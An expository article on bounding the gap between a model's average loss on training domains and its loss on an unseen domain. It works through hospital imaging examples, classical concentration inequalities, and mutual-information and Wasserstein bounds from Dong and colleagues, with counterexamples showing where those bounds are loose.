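# Bounding the gap between average loss on training domains and loss on an unseen domain

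## Training domains, unseen domains and the gap between them

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that studies how models trained on data from several sources, such as hospitals, camera sites or image styles, perform on a new source that supplied no training data. The developer can measure the model's average loss on the training sources and wants to know how much higher the loss may be on the new one. Several families of theorems bound this difference. Each assumes some relationship between the training sources and the new source, and that assumption largely determines how useful the bound is.

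Camelyon17-WILDS, for example, is a public collection of small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports results for a standard image network trained on patches from three of the hospitals. The network correctly classified 96.8% of its training patches and 96.6% of held-out patches from the same three hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two.

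*WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced this version of the data, reports much higher accuracy at the test hospital once training includes some of that hospital's own patches, so harder patches at the new hospitals do not explain the drop. Accuracy at the test hospital also varies so much between random seeds that the benchmark's organisers ask for ten training runs, rather than the three that suffice on other datasets.

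A chest X-ray study shows one way such a drop can arise. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.931 on new films pooled from the two training hospitals and 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. But on the training hospitals separately, the AUC was only 0.733 and 0.805. Much of the pooled score came from recognising the hospital, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network could tell the two hospitals' films apart more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the frame.

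Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With pneumonia rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. So the model had learned a pattern that improved its predictions at the training hospitals but didn't help in Indiana.

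Newer models still encode which medical centre an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten large pathology models in which the centre could be predicted from the features of nine of them with 93–99% accuracy.

### Three risks and a gap

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label. For the tumour detector, one domain is the stream of patches from one hospital together with the pathologists' verdicts. Dong, Gong and colleagues, in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, assume a meta-distribution ν, a distribution over domains from which nature draws every hospital, seen or unseen. The m source domains $D_1,\dots,D_m$ supply training data. The m′ target domains $D'_1,\dots,D'_{m'}$ supply none. Write $L_d(w)$ for the expected loss of model w on domain d. Then the source risk, the average risk and the target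 risk are

$$L_s(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_{D_i}(w),\qquad L(w)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\nu}[L_D(w)],\qquad L_t(w)=\frac{1}{m'}\sum_{k=1}^{m'}L_{D'_k}(w).$$

The domain generalisation gap is $|L_t-L_s|$, the absolute difference between target risk and source risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. With this loss, the tumour detector has a source risk of about 0.034, estimated from the held-back patches, and a target risk of (0.213 + 0.327)/2 = 0.270, so the gap is about 0.236. Its average risk $L$ is unknown, because measuring it would take data from every hospital the meta-distribution can produce.

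The guarantee that Dong and colleagues seek has the form

$$P\{|L_t(W)-L_s(W)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\delta.$$

The trained model is written as a capital W because it is random. It depends on which hospitals happened to supply data and on the randomness of training, and the probability is over both of these and the draw of the targets. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, target and source error would differ by ten percentage points or more at most one time in twenty.

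A small gap does not by itself mean that a model performs well. A model that answers by coin toss has an error rate of one half on every domain, so its gap is zero. Dong and colleagues therefore minimise the source risk subject to the condition on the gap, and any bound on the gap should be read together with the source risk.

The average risk $L$ makes the gap easier to bound, because $|L_t-L_s|\le|L_t-L|+|L-L_s|$. Training has no access to the target domains, so for a given model the target risk $L_t$ is an unbiased estimate of $L$. The source risk $L_s$ is usually below $L$ because the model was fitted to the source domains.

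### Too few examples, too few domains

Developers never observe the source risk exactly either. They observe the empirical risk, which is the average loss on n examples from each source domain. The empirical risk can differ from L because m domains are sampled first, and then n examples are sampled from each. Adding more patients per hospital reduces the error from sampling examples but not the error from sampling domains.

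Suppose a fixed model errs on 5% of cases at 80% of hospitals and on 30% of cases at the rest. Its average risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. At a hospital with the lower error rate, 100,000 independent test cases give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 0.0007. But if only three hospitals take part, the probability that all three have the lower rate is 0.8³ = 0.512. In that case, the developer measures a 5% error rate precisely and has no sign of the 30%. With twenty hospitals, the chance of missing it falls to about 1%.

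The tumour data have this lopsided shape. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each hospital, so n is about 100,000 and m is 3. Patches from the same slide are far from independent, and the held-back patches come from the same 30 slides. The near-perfect match between 96.8% and 96.6% is therefore weak evidence about new slides from the training hospitals, and even weaker evidence about new hospitals.

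Studies can easily confuse performance on training domains with performance on unseen ones. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models of antibiotic resistance from the records of four US medical centres. For one antibiotic, the AUC of a model trained only on Stanford data fell from 0.838 to 0.738 at a hospital in North Carolina. Models trained on pooled data from all four centres did well at all four, but the paper notes that this measures performance at hospitals represented in training, not transfer to a hospital outside the training data.

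Holding out whole hospitals tests performance on an unseen domain more directly. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* describes such a test on seven hospitals in one Chinese province, each left out of training in turn. AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.684 on average, and values for individual hospitals ranged at least from 0.654 to 0.736, even though all seven share a surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow.

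### Why some link is needed

Without an assumption that connects the training domains to the unseen domain, no amount of training data can guarantee anything about loss on the unseen domain. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) gives the basic example, in which all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one is markedly different.

Suppose the input is a single bit x, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct label equals x at every source hospital. Consider two possible targets, A, where the label is again x, and B, where it is 1 − x. The training data are the same in both cases, so any learning method produces the same model. Its prediction for any given x is right at one target and wrong at the other, so its error rates at A and B add up to exactly 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The same would be true with a thousand identical source hospitals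 and a million patients at each.

A meta-distribution adds the assumption that hospitals are drawn independently from a population in which a fraction $p$ reverse the label. Twenty draws then contain no reversed hospital with probability $(1-p)^{20}$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.14. Seeing twenty hospitals with no reversal is therefore evidence that reversed hospitals are uncommon, but it does not limit the loss at a hospital that is reversed.

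The oldest way in this field to link training domains to an unseen one is to assume a shared meta-distribution. In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott's *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* considered how to sort cells in blood samples. Each patient is a domain, experts have already sorted the cells of past patients, and the laboratory wants a classifier for the next patient. The paper assumed that patients' distributions are drawn independently from one distribution over distributions, and used this assumption to prove a learning bound. In its experiment, with ten patients for training and 25 for testing, a classifier trained on the pooled data misclassified 1.41% of cells from the training patients and 2.32% from new ones.

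*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits the two-stage sampling model to work by Jonathan Baxter from 1997 and 2000. The name "domain generalization" came later, from Muandet and co-authors, according to the survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

Other guarantees replace the meta-distribution with the assumption that the target lies close to the sources. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that assumes the same rule connects inputs to labels in every domain. The bound grows with the distance between the target's input distribution and the nearest weighted mixture of the sources' input distributions. This approach suits a developer who knows something about the particular target and cares little about hospitals in general.

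Domain knowledge can sometimes bring an unseen domain closer to the training domains. The five hospitals in the tumour data stain their tissue differently. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports that a network trained on three of them had an AUC of about 0.998 on those hospitals and 0.754 at an unseen one. The researchers then used a physical model of how stain absorbs light to re-render every image in a common set of stain colours. This cut the new hospital's colour offset from 3.0 to 0.4 training standard deviations and raised its AUC to 0.984. Using a random recolouring of the same mathematical form instead lowered the AUC to 0.631, so the gain came from knowing how the hospitals differ.

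Dwork and colleagues make the weakest assumption about how the sources relate to the target. They assume that some predictor in the class has low error on every source domain, and place no condition on the target. The two-target example shows that this assumption cannot give an absolute guarantee on target error, so their guarantee instead compares the learner's target error with that of the worst predictor that the source data do not rule out.

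### Averages and tails

Most of the guarantees use three classical inequalities to turn an average into a statement about probability. We can compare the inequalities on the fixed model from before, which has 5% error at four hospitals in five and 30% at the rest. Its risk is 0.05 away from the average of 0.10 at most hospitals and 0.20 away at the others. The mean distance, or risk spread, is $\mathbb{E}|L_D-L|$ = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The variance of its risk across hospitals is 0.01.

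Markov's inequality states that $P(V\ge a)\le \mathbb{E}[V]/a$ for any nonnegative quantity V and any $a>0$. If V is the distance between a hospital's loss and the average L, its mean is 0.08, so the chance that a hospital is at least 0.20 from L is at most 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. The true chance is 0.2. When $a\le 0.08$, the bound is at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance: $P(|V-\mathbb{E}V|\ge a)\le \mathrm{Var}(V)/a^2$. For the same event, it gives a bound of 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. Its advantage grows when V is an average over m′ independent domains, because the variance then shrinks by a factor of m′.

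Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of m′ independent quantities, each in an interval of length M, differs from its mean by a or more. The bound is $2\exp(-2m'a^2/M^2)$, which falls exponentially with the number of domains. It doesn't use the variance, so choosing an interval wider than necessary weakens the bound considerably. The table gives each inequality's bound on the probability that the model's target risk differs from L by 0.10 or more.

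| Unseen hospitals (m′) | Markov | Chebyshev | Hoeffding, risks known to lie in [0, 1] | Hoeffding, risks known to lie in [0.05, 0.30] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | above 1 | 0.0007 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Markov's inequality is the only one of the three that gives an informative bound for a single unseen hospital, which is the situation most users are in. It also does not require the domains to be independent.

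All this holds for a fixed model, but training chooses a model for doing well on the source domains. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, each with 5% error at its own random fifth of all hospitals and 30% elsewhere, so every candidate has an average risk of 0.25. With three source hospitals, the probability that all three fall in a given candidate's favourable fifth is 0.2³ = 0.008, so about eight candidates will have a source risk of 0.05. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the lowest training loss, will pick one of those eight, whose average risk is still 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each candidate named in advance but not for the selected one, because the selection depends on the source hospitals. Information theory offers a way to measure that dependence.

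### Measuring dependence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P = Q, and its value depends on the order of the two distributions. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates the asymmetry with a fair die and a loaded die that lands only on even numbers. The divergence of the loaded die from the fair one is log 2 ≈ 0.69. In the other direction it is infinite, because a single odd roll rules out the loaded die. A bound based on KL divergence can likewise become infinite if the target domain contains cases that never occur in the source domains.

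The divergences are less extreme for the pneumonia labels in the X-ray study, where a label is positive with probability 0.012 at NIH and 0.342 at Mount Sinai. The divergence of the NIH labels from the Mount Sinai labels is 0.36 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.88 nats.

Mutual information I(A;B) is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of A and B from the product of their marginals, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. If an X-ray is drawn from NIH or Mount Sinai with equal probability and D is the hospital, the pneumonia label alone carries 0.11 nats about D, out of a possible log 2 ≈ 0.69. A network can reliably identify the hospital from the image, so the image carries nearly all 0.69 nats.

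Dong and colleagues use the mutual information I(Z;D) between an example Z = (X, Y) and its domain as their measure of domain shift, and split it in two:

$$I(Z;D)=I(X;D)+I(Y;D\mid X).$$

A difference between domains in the inputs is called covariate shift, and a difference in how labels depend on inputs is called concept shift. In the X-ray case, the measure of difference between domains is at its maximum for two hospitals, and a metal token in the corner of the film is enough to produce that value. The measure registers any difference between domains, whether or not it matters for diagnosis.

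Mutual information can also measure how much a trained model W reveals about its source hospital $D_1$. Suppose half of all hospitals are type A and half are type B. If the model records the hospital's type without error, and nothing else about the hospital, then $I(W;D_1)$ = 0.69 nats. If the record is wrong one time in ten, the value falls to 0.37 nats. If the type has no effect on the model, the value is zero. By the data processing inequality, a model that depends on a hospital only through its n training examples contains no more information about that hospital than the examples do.

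To get from nats to losses, one more property is needed. A random variable V is σ-sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(V-\mathbb{E}V)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda.$$

Any random variable confined to [0, M] is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ = M/2, so an error indicator that is 0 or 1 has σ = 1/2. For a fair coin X (0 or 1) and λ = 2, the left side of the sub-Gaussian inequality E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) is 1.54 and the right side is 1.65.

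KL divergence and the sub-Gaussian property meet in a result of Donsker and Varadhan, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use throughout. For any function g with a finite exponential average under Q, it states that $\mathbb{E}_P[g]\le D_{KL}(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{g}]$. Take a loss f that is σ-sub-Gaussian under Q and set $g=\lambda(f-\mathbb{E}_Q f)$ with λ > 0. The last term is then at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

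$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le\frac{D_{KL}(P\|Q)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of λ turns the right side into $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{KL}(P\|Q)}$. Negative λ gives the same limit in the other direction. So if two distributions are close in KL divergence, no sub-Gaussian loss can have very different averages under them.

For the pneumonia labels, with σ = 1/2 and a divergence of 0.36 nats, the inequality allows the two hospitals' rates to differ by up to 0.42. They actually differ by 0.33, which gives a sense of how much slack to expect.

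## Bounding the training side with the information a model keeps about each domain

The training side of the gap is the distance between source risk $L_s(W)$ and average risk $L(W)$, that is, between a model's loss at the hospitals that supplied its data and its loss at hospitals in general. Theorem 8 of Dong and colleagues limits this distance by how much the trained model reveals about each source hospital. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then

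$$P\{|L_s(W)-L(W)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac{M}{m\varepsilon\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}|L_D(W)-L(W)|.$$

The first term contains the per-domain information $I(W;D_i)$, the mutual information between the model and source domain i. The second term is the risk spread divided by ε. In the risk spread, D is a domain not used in training, so this term depends on how unevenly the model performs across hospitals in general. Dong and colleagues bound the risk spread separately, using the domain differences that remain in the model's representation.

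Every source domain must come from the meta-distribution, but the sources need not be independent. The theorem therefore also covers hospitals sampled without replacement from a finite list.

The approach comes from ordinary generalisation, where the training set is n independent examples from a single distribution. Xu and Raginsky showed in 2017 that the expected difference between population loss and training loss is small when the model contains little information about the training set as a whole. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) replaced the information about the whole set with a separate information term for each example. Theorem 8 instead has one term for each domain.

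### From information to probability

The proof begins with the inequality derived from Donsker and Varadhan's result, which limits how far the averages of a sub-Gaussian function can differ between two distributions that are close in KL divergence. Let P be the joint distribution of the model and a hospital that helped to train it, $(W,D_i)$. Let Q be the distribution of the same model paired with an unrelated hospital, $(W,D)$. The model taken alone has the same distribution in both cases, and so does the hospital. Only the dependence between them differs, and the KL divergence of P from Q is by definition $I(W;D_i)$. So for any function f that is σ-sub-Gaussian under Q,

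$$\big|\mathbb{E}f(W,D_i)-\mathbb{E}f(W,D)\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{2I(W;D_i)}.$$

Dong and colleagues take this lemma from Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*. The tail condition on f applies to a random model paired with a random domain, which differs from requiring it for each fixed model. Bu and colleagues give the example of the loss w + z, where z is normal and w follows a Cauchy distribution. This loss is normally distributed for each fixed w, but it has no mean when w varies, because the Cauchy distribution's tails are too heavy. A loss confined to [0, M] satisfies both conditions.

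The next step is to choose f. Dong and colleagues use the distance between a domain's loss and the average loss, $f(w,d)=|L_d(w)-L(w)|$. This lies between 0 and M, so it is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2, and the lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}|L_{D_i}(W)-L(W)|\le\mathbb{E}|L_D(W)-L(W)|+M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}I(W;D_i)}.$$

The left side is the average distance between the loss at source hospital i and L, taken over runs of the whole procedure. The first term on the right is the same average for a fresh hospital. If M = 1 and the model contains 0.02 nats of information about hospital i, the square root is 0.1, so the average distance for the source hospital can exceed that for the fresh hospital by at most 0.1.

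This inequality holds for one source domain at a time, but the source risk is an average over m of them. The triangle inequality connects the two, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

$$|L_s(W)-L(W)|=\Big|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_{D_i}(W)-L(W)\big)\Big|\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}|L_{D_i}(W)-L(W)|.$$

Taking expectations and inserting the previous bound for each i yields

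$$\mathbb{E}|L_s(W)-L(W)|\le\mathbb{E}|L_D(W)-L(W)|+\frac{M}{m\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}.$$

Finally, applying Markov's inequality to $|L_s-L|$ divides the right side by ε and gives Theorem 8. Markov's inequality uses only the mean, so halving the failure probability requires doubling ε.

### What the information term measures

Mutual information is also an average of KL divergences:

$$I(W;D_i)=\mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[D_{KL}(P_{W|D_i}\,\|\,P_W)\big].$$

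Suppose a developer trained a model many times, each time with a new draw of m hospitals and a new random seed. $P_W$ is the distribution of the resulting models. $P_{W|D_i}$ is the distribution from only the runs in which source i was one particular hospital, while the other sources still varied. If the two distributions are the same whichever hospital is source i, then $I(W;D_i)$ is zero.

Dong and colleagues interpret a low $I(W;D_i)$ as a sign that the model has kept the patterns that hospitals share and discarded those peculiar to a single hospital. If tumour cells have the same misshapen nuclei everywhere, a network will learn about nuclei whichever hospitals supply the slides, and what it learns can't be used to identify those hospitals. A chest X-ray model that relies on Mount Sinai's metal token does depend on which hospitals were drawn, because training without Mount Sinai would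 have produced a different model. Dong and colleagues also prove that making the gradients from different domains more similar during training can lower $I(W;D_i)$.

However, a low value does not show that a model is good, because a model that answers by coin toss carries no information about any hospital.

The theorem gives a small bound only if the model keeps very little information about each domain. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 7.1 times the average of $\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}$. If the model keeps equal information about every domain, this term is at most 0.05 only when each $I(W;D_i)$ is at most 0.00005 nats. Suppose again that half of all hospitals are type A and half are type B. A record of one hospital's type that is right 50.5% of the time already carries 0.00005 nats of information about that type.

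Adding source hospitals helps if it reduces each hospital's influence on the result. Suppose m is odd and training produces a model that specialises in whichever type is more common among the m sources. The binomial distribution gives the following values.

| Source hospitals (m) | Information per hospital (nats) | Sum over hospitals (nats) | First term of the bound, M = 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
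| 3 | 0.131 | 0.39 | 2.56 |
| 11 | 0.031 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| 101 | 0.0032 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10,001 | 0.00003 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The information per hospital falls roughly as 1/m, so the first term falls as $1/\sqrt m$. Even for this simple learner, which extracts one bit from all its sources together, the first term doesn't drop to 0.05 until there are more than 6,000 hospitals.

A real network's weights could contain far more information about its training domains. Suppose the meta-distribution is a list of 1,000 equally likely hospitals, and three of them, sampled without replacement, supply the data. If someone could work out from the final weights which three they were, though not their order, each $I(W;D_i)$ would be log(1000/3) ≈ 5.8 nats and the first term would be about 17, which is useless as a bound on a probability. For the tumour detector, nobody can check how close these values are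 to the true ones, because that would require retraining the network on many different sets of hospitals and the collection has only five.

Harutyunyan and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for ordinary training sets. With deterministic training, each choice of training data most likely produces different weights, so the information measured in the weights is either infinite or as large as it can be. The weights may also contain information that never affects a prediction. If a network stored the name of a source hospital in an unused parameter, $I(W;D_i)$ would rise while every loss stayed the same.

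Their remedy is to measure how much the model's predictions reveal about which examples it was trained on. They arrange 2n examples in n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The bound then depends on how well the trained model's predictions on a pair reveal the result of the toss. In their experiments, the bound stayed close to the true generalisation error, including for a three-million-parameter network trained deterministically on 4,000 examples, which had a generalisation error of 1%. However, the experiments tested new examples from the same distribution, not new domains.

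### Information about single domains and about all of them

The per-domain terms have a simple relation to the information the model carries about the whole set of sources, $D_s=(D_1,\dots,D_m)$, provided that the source domains are independent. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(W;D_s)=I(W;D_1)+I(W;D_2,\dots,D_m\mid D_1).$$

By independence, $D_1$ on its own tells us nothing about the other domains. Knowing $D_1$ as well as W can therefore only add to what W alone reveals about them, so the last term is at least $I(W;D_2,\dots,D_m)$. Applying the same argument to $D_2$, then $D_3$ and so on gives

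$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}I(W;D_i)\le I(W;D_s).$$

For the majority learner in the table, $I(W;D_s)$ is 0.69 nats at every m, about twice the sum of the per-domain terms. If the sources are not independent, the sum can exceed the joint information. For example, if all ten sources were copies of one hospital and the model recorded that hospital's type, each per-domain term would be 0.69 nats and the sum would be 6.9, while the joint information would still be 0.69.

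Since the square root is concave, the inequality also implies that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;D_s)}{m}}.$$

So the first term of Theorem 8 shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$ whenever the total information stays fixed. If the model contains one bit of information about all its sources together, about 14,000 independent source domains are always enough to reduce the first term to 0.05 at ε = 0.1.

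The per-domain terms can stay finite even when the joint information is infinite. Bu and colleagues show this for the average of n normally distributed observations. The average is an exact function of the data, so its information about the full data set is infinite, but it depends only slightly on any single observation. Similarly, if each of m source hospitals has one normally distributed characteristic and the model stores the mean of these values, the per-domain information is ½ log(m/(m − 1)), or about 0.05 nats for ten hospitals.

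In this same averaging problem, the bound based on individual observations is finite but loose. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* that, with squared error as the loss, the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ while the true generalisation error falls as $1/n$.

Per-domain information can also be zero even when the model depends on the source domains jointly. Dong and colleagues give an example in which each source domain is an independent fair bit and the model is their exclusive-or (XOR), which equals 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. In terms of hospitals, the model has one setting if an odd number of its sources are type A and another if the number is even. With at least two sources, knowing one hospital's type leaves both settings equally likely, so every $I(W;D_i)$ is zero. But the types of all the hospitals together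 determine the setting, so $I(W;D_s)$ = log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

Dong and colleagues use the example to show that a model with zero information about each source domain, $I(W;D_i)=0$, may still have learned something from the sources as a group. The example also weakens their interpretation of the information term, because the parity of a list of hospitals is not a pattern the hospitals share.

### The average gap and a version with distances between models

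The lemma gives a simpler result when f is the domain loss itself, $f(w,d)=L_d(w)$, with no absolute value. The expectation of $L_D(W)$ for a fresh domain is the expectation of L(W), so the risk spread never appears:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L_s(W)]-\mathbb{E}[L(W)]\big|\le\frac{M}{m\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}.$$

This is the result of Bu and colleagues with domains in place of examples. It bounds the gap averaged over many repetitions of the project, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) studies the same quantity for clients, such as phones or hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their data. It defines the participation gap as the difference in expected test performance between participating and non-participating clients.

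The inequality can be very accurate for the average gap. Suppose the majority learner has a loss of 0.1 at hospitals of the type it picks and 0.3 at the others. Its average risk is 0.2 whichever type it picks. With eleven source hospitals, its source risk averages 0.0246 lower, because most of the sources are of the type it picked. Domain losses confined to [0.1, 0.3] have σ = 0.1, so the lemma gives a limit of 0.0247. A developer who knew only that losses lie between 0 and 1 would get a limit five times as large.

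Information can nevertheless exaggerate the effect of a hospital, because it ignores how similar two models are. Theorem 10 of Dong and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance instead. For two distributions over models, this is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the first distribution into the second. If the loss is β′-Lipschitz in the model, meaning that it changes by at most β′ for each unit of distance between models, then

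$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L_s(W)]-\mathbb{E}[L(W)]\big|\le\frac{\beta'}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[\mathrm{Wass}(P_{W|D_i},P_W)\big].$$

The proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which states that the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the largest difference $\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ over all 1-Lipschitz functions f. For a given source domain d, $L_d(w)/\beta'$ is 1-Lipschitz. The expected loss on d therefore differs by at most $\beta'\,\mathrm{Wass}(P_{W|D_i=d},P_W)$ between models trained with d as source i and models in general. Averaging over the draw of domains and over i completes the proof.

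Suppose a model is a single number, equal to 0.500 if the first source hospital is type A and 0.501 if it is type B. The number fully determines the type, so $I(W;D_1)$ is 0.69 nats, and with M = 1 the information bound allows an expected difference of up to 0.59 at that hospital. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.0005, because half of the probability has to move by 0.001, so with β′ = 1 Theorem 10 limits the difference to 0.0005. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this contrast to KL divergence, which depends only on the ratio of two densities and not on how far apart the models lie.

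The information bound follows from Theorem 10 if the distance between any two different models is set to 1. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so its average over domains is at most $\sqrt{I(W;D_i)/2}$. A loss in [0, M] changes by at most M between any two models, so β′ = M, which gives the earlier bound.

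With an ordinary distance between weights, Theorem 10's advantage over the information bound depends on β′. If the loss in the one-number example could change by 10,000 per unit, Theorem 10 would give a bound of 5, which is worse. An error rate may have no finite β′, since a tiny change in a weight can flip a prediction. The theorem is better suited to smooth losses and to networks whose sensitivity to their weights is limited.

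Theorem 10 also bounds only the average gap. The Wasserstein distance can replace information in a tail bound like Theorem 8, because $|L_d(w)-L(w)|$ is 2β′-Lipschitz in w. However, the risk spread then reappears in the bound because of the absolute value.

### A learner that ignores its data

The following test is not in Dong and colleagues' paper. Suppose a learner returns the same model whatever data it receives, and the model's loss is 0.1 at half of all hospitals and 0.3 at the other half. The model doesn't depend on the source hospitals' data, so every $I(W;D_i)$ is zero and the first term of Theorem 8 disappears. The average risk is 0.2, and every hospital's risk differs from it by 0.1, so the risk spread is 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the theorem bounds the probability of a gap of 0.1 or more by 0.1/0.1 = 1, for any number of source hospitals.

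The source risk differs from 0.2 by as much as 0.1 only if all m hospitals have the same loss. For ten independent hospitals, the true probability of this is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.1, because the variance of a single hospital's loss is 0.01 and the variance of an average of ten is 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to losses in [0.1, 0.3], gives an upper bound of 2e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.013.

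| Source hospitals (m) | Theorem 8 | Markov, using the true mean of the gap | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | above 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

The bound does not improve with m because the triangle inequality moves the absolute value inside the average. If five of the ten hospitals have a loss of 0.1 and five have a loss of 0.3, their deviations cancel and the source risk is 0.2. After the triangle inequality, the deviations can't cancel, and each hospital contributes 0.1. Over random draws of ten hospitals, the mean of $|L_s-L|$ is 0.025, but this step replaces it with 0.1.

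Markov's inequality is also loose. Even when applied to the true mean, it gives 0.25 at ten hospitals, far above 0.002. But that bound falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so the triangle inequality alone explains why the theorem gives 1 for every m.

Choosing a different ε doesn't make the bound useful in this example. The bound exceeds 1 when ε is below 0.1. For larger ε it drops below 1, but no set of source hospitals can produce a gap as large as ε, so the true probability is zero. At ε = 0.2, for instance, the bound is still one half.

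The comparison favors Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities because they rely on two assumptions that Theorem 8 does not need. The first is that the source hospitals are independent. If all ten hospitals belonged to one chain and always had the same loss as each other, the gap would be 0.1 every time and Theorem 8's answer of 1 would be correct. The second is that the model is fixed, whereas Theorem 8 also covers models that depend on their sources.

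The second advantage matters more, because a model can depend on its sources in a way that stops the deviations from cancelling, yet contain no information about any single source. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) constructs such a case for ordinary training examples. Its learner divides all possible examples into groups, one of which is the training set, and gives every example in a group the same loss. The learner's output is statistically independent of each training example and its average generalisation gap is zero, but with probability at least one half, its population loss differs from its training loss by at least 1/4.

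We can adapt their idea to the hospitals in the test. Suppose the m source hospitals are drawn independently and uniformly from a long list, and every available model has a loss of 0.1 at some half of the list and 0.3 at the other half. The learner tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a random model whose low-loss half contains all the source hospitals. On tails, it picks a random model whose high-loss half contains all of them. Someone who sees the chosen model knows that the sources are all in one half, but not which half. Every hospital on the list is still equally likely to have been source i, so $I(W;D_i)$ is zero for every i.

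This learner has the same average risk (0.2), risk spread (0.1) and per-domain information (zero) as the constant learner, so Theorem 8 gives both the same bound of 1. But this learner's source risk is always either 0.1 or 0.3, which makes the gap 0.1 on every run. The probability being bounded is therefore exactly 1, however many source hospitals there are, compared with 0.002 for the constant learner with ten. So no bound that uses only the risk spread and the per-domain information could be tighter for the constant learner without being false for this one, even if it assumed independent sources.

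Real training methods are unlikely to behave like this. Harutyunyan and colleagues noted in 2022 that the training loss in their own example is sometimes higher than the population loss, which is rare in practice. If the source risk never exceeded the average risk, the mean of $|L_s-L|$ would equal the average gap, and the per-domain information would bound the probability with no need for the risk spread. Dong and colleagues describe a source risk below $L$ as the common case, but the argument needs the source risk never to exceed $L$, and the constant learner's is above $L$ as often as it is below.

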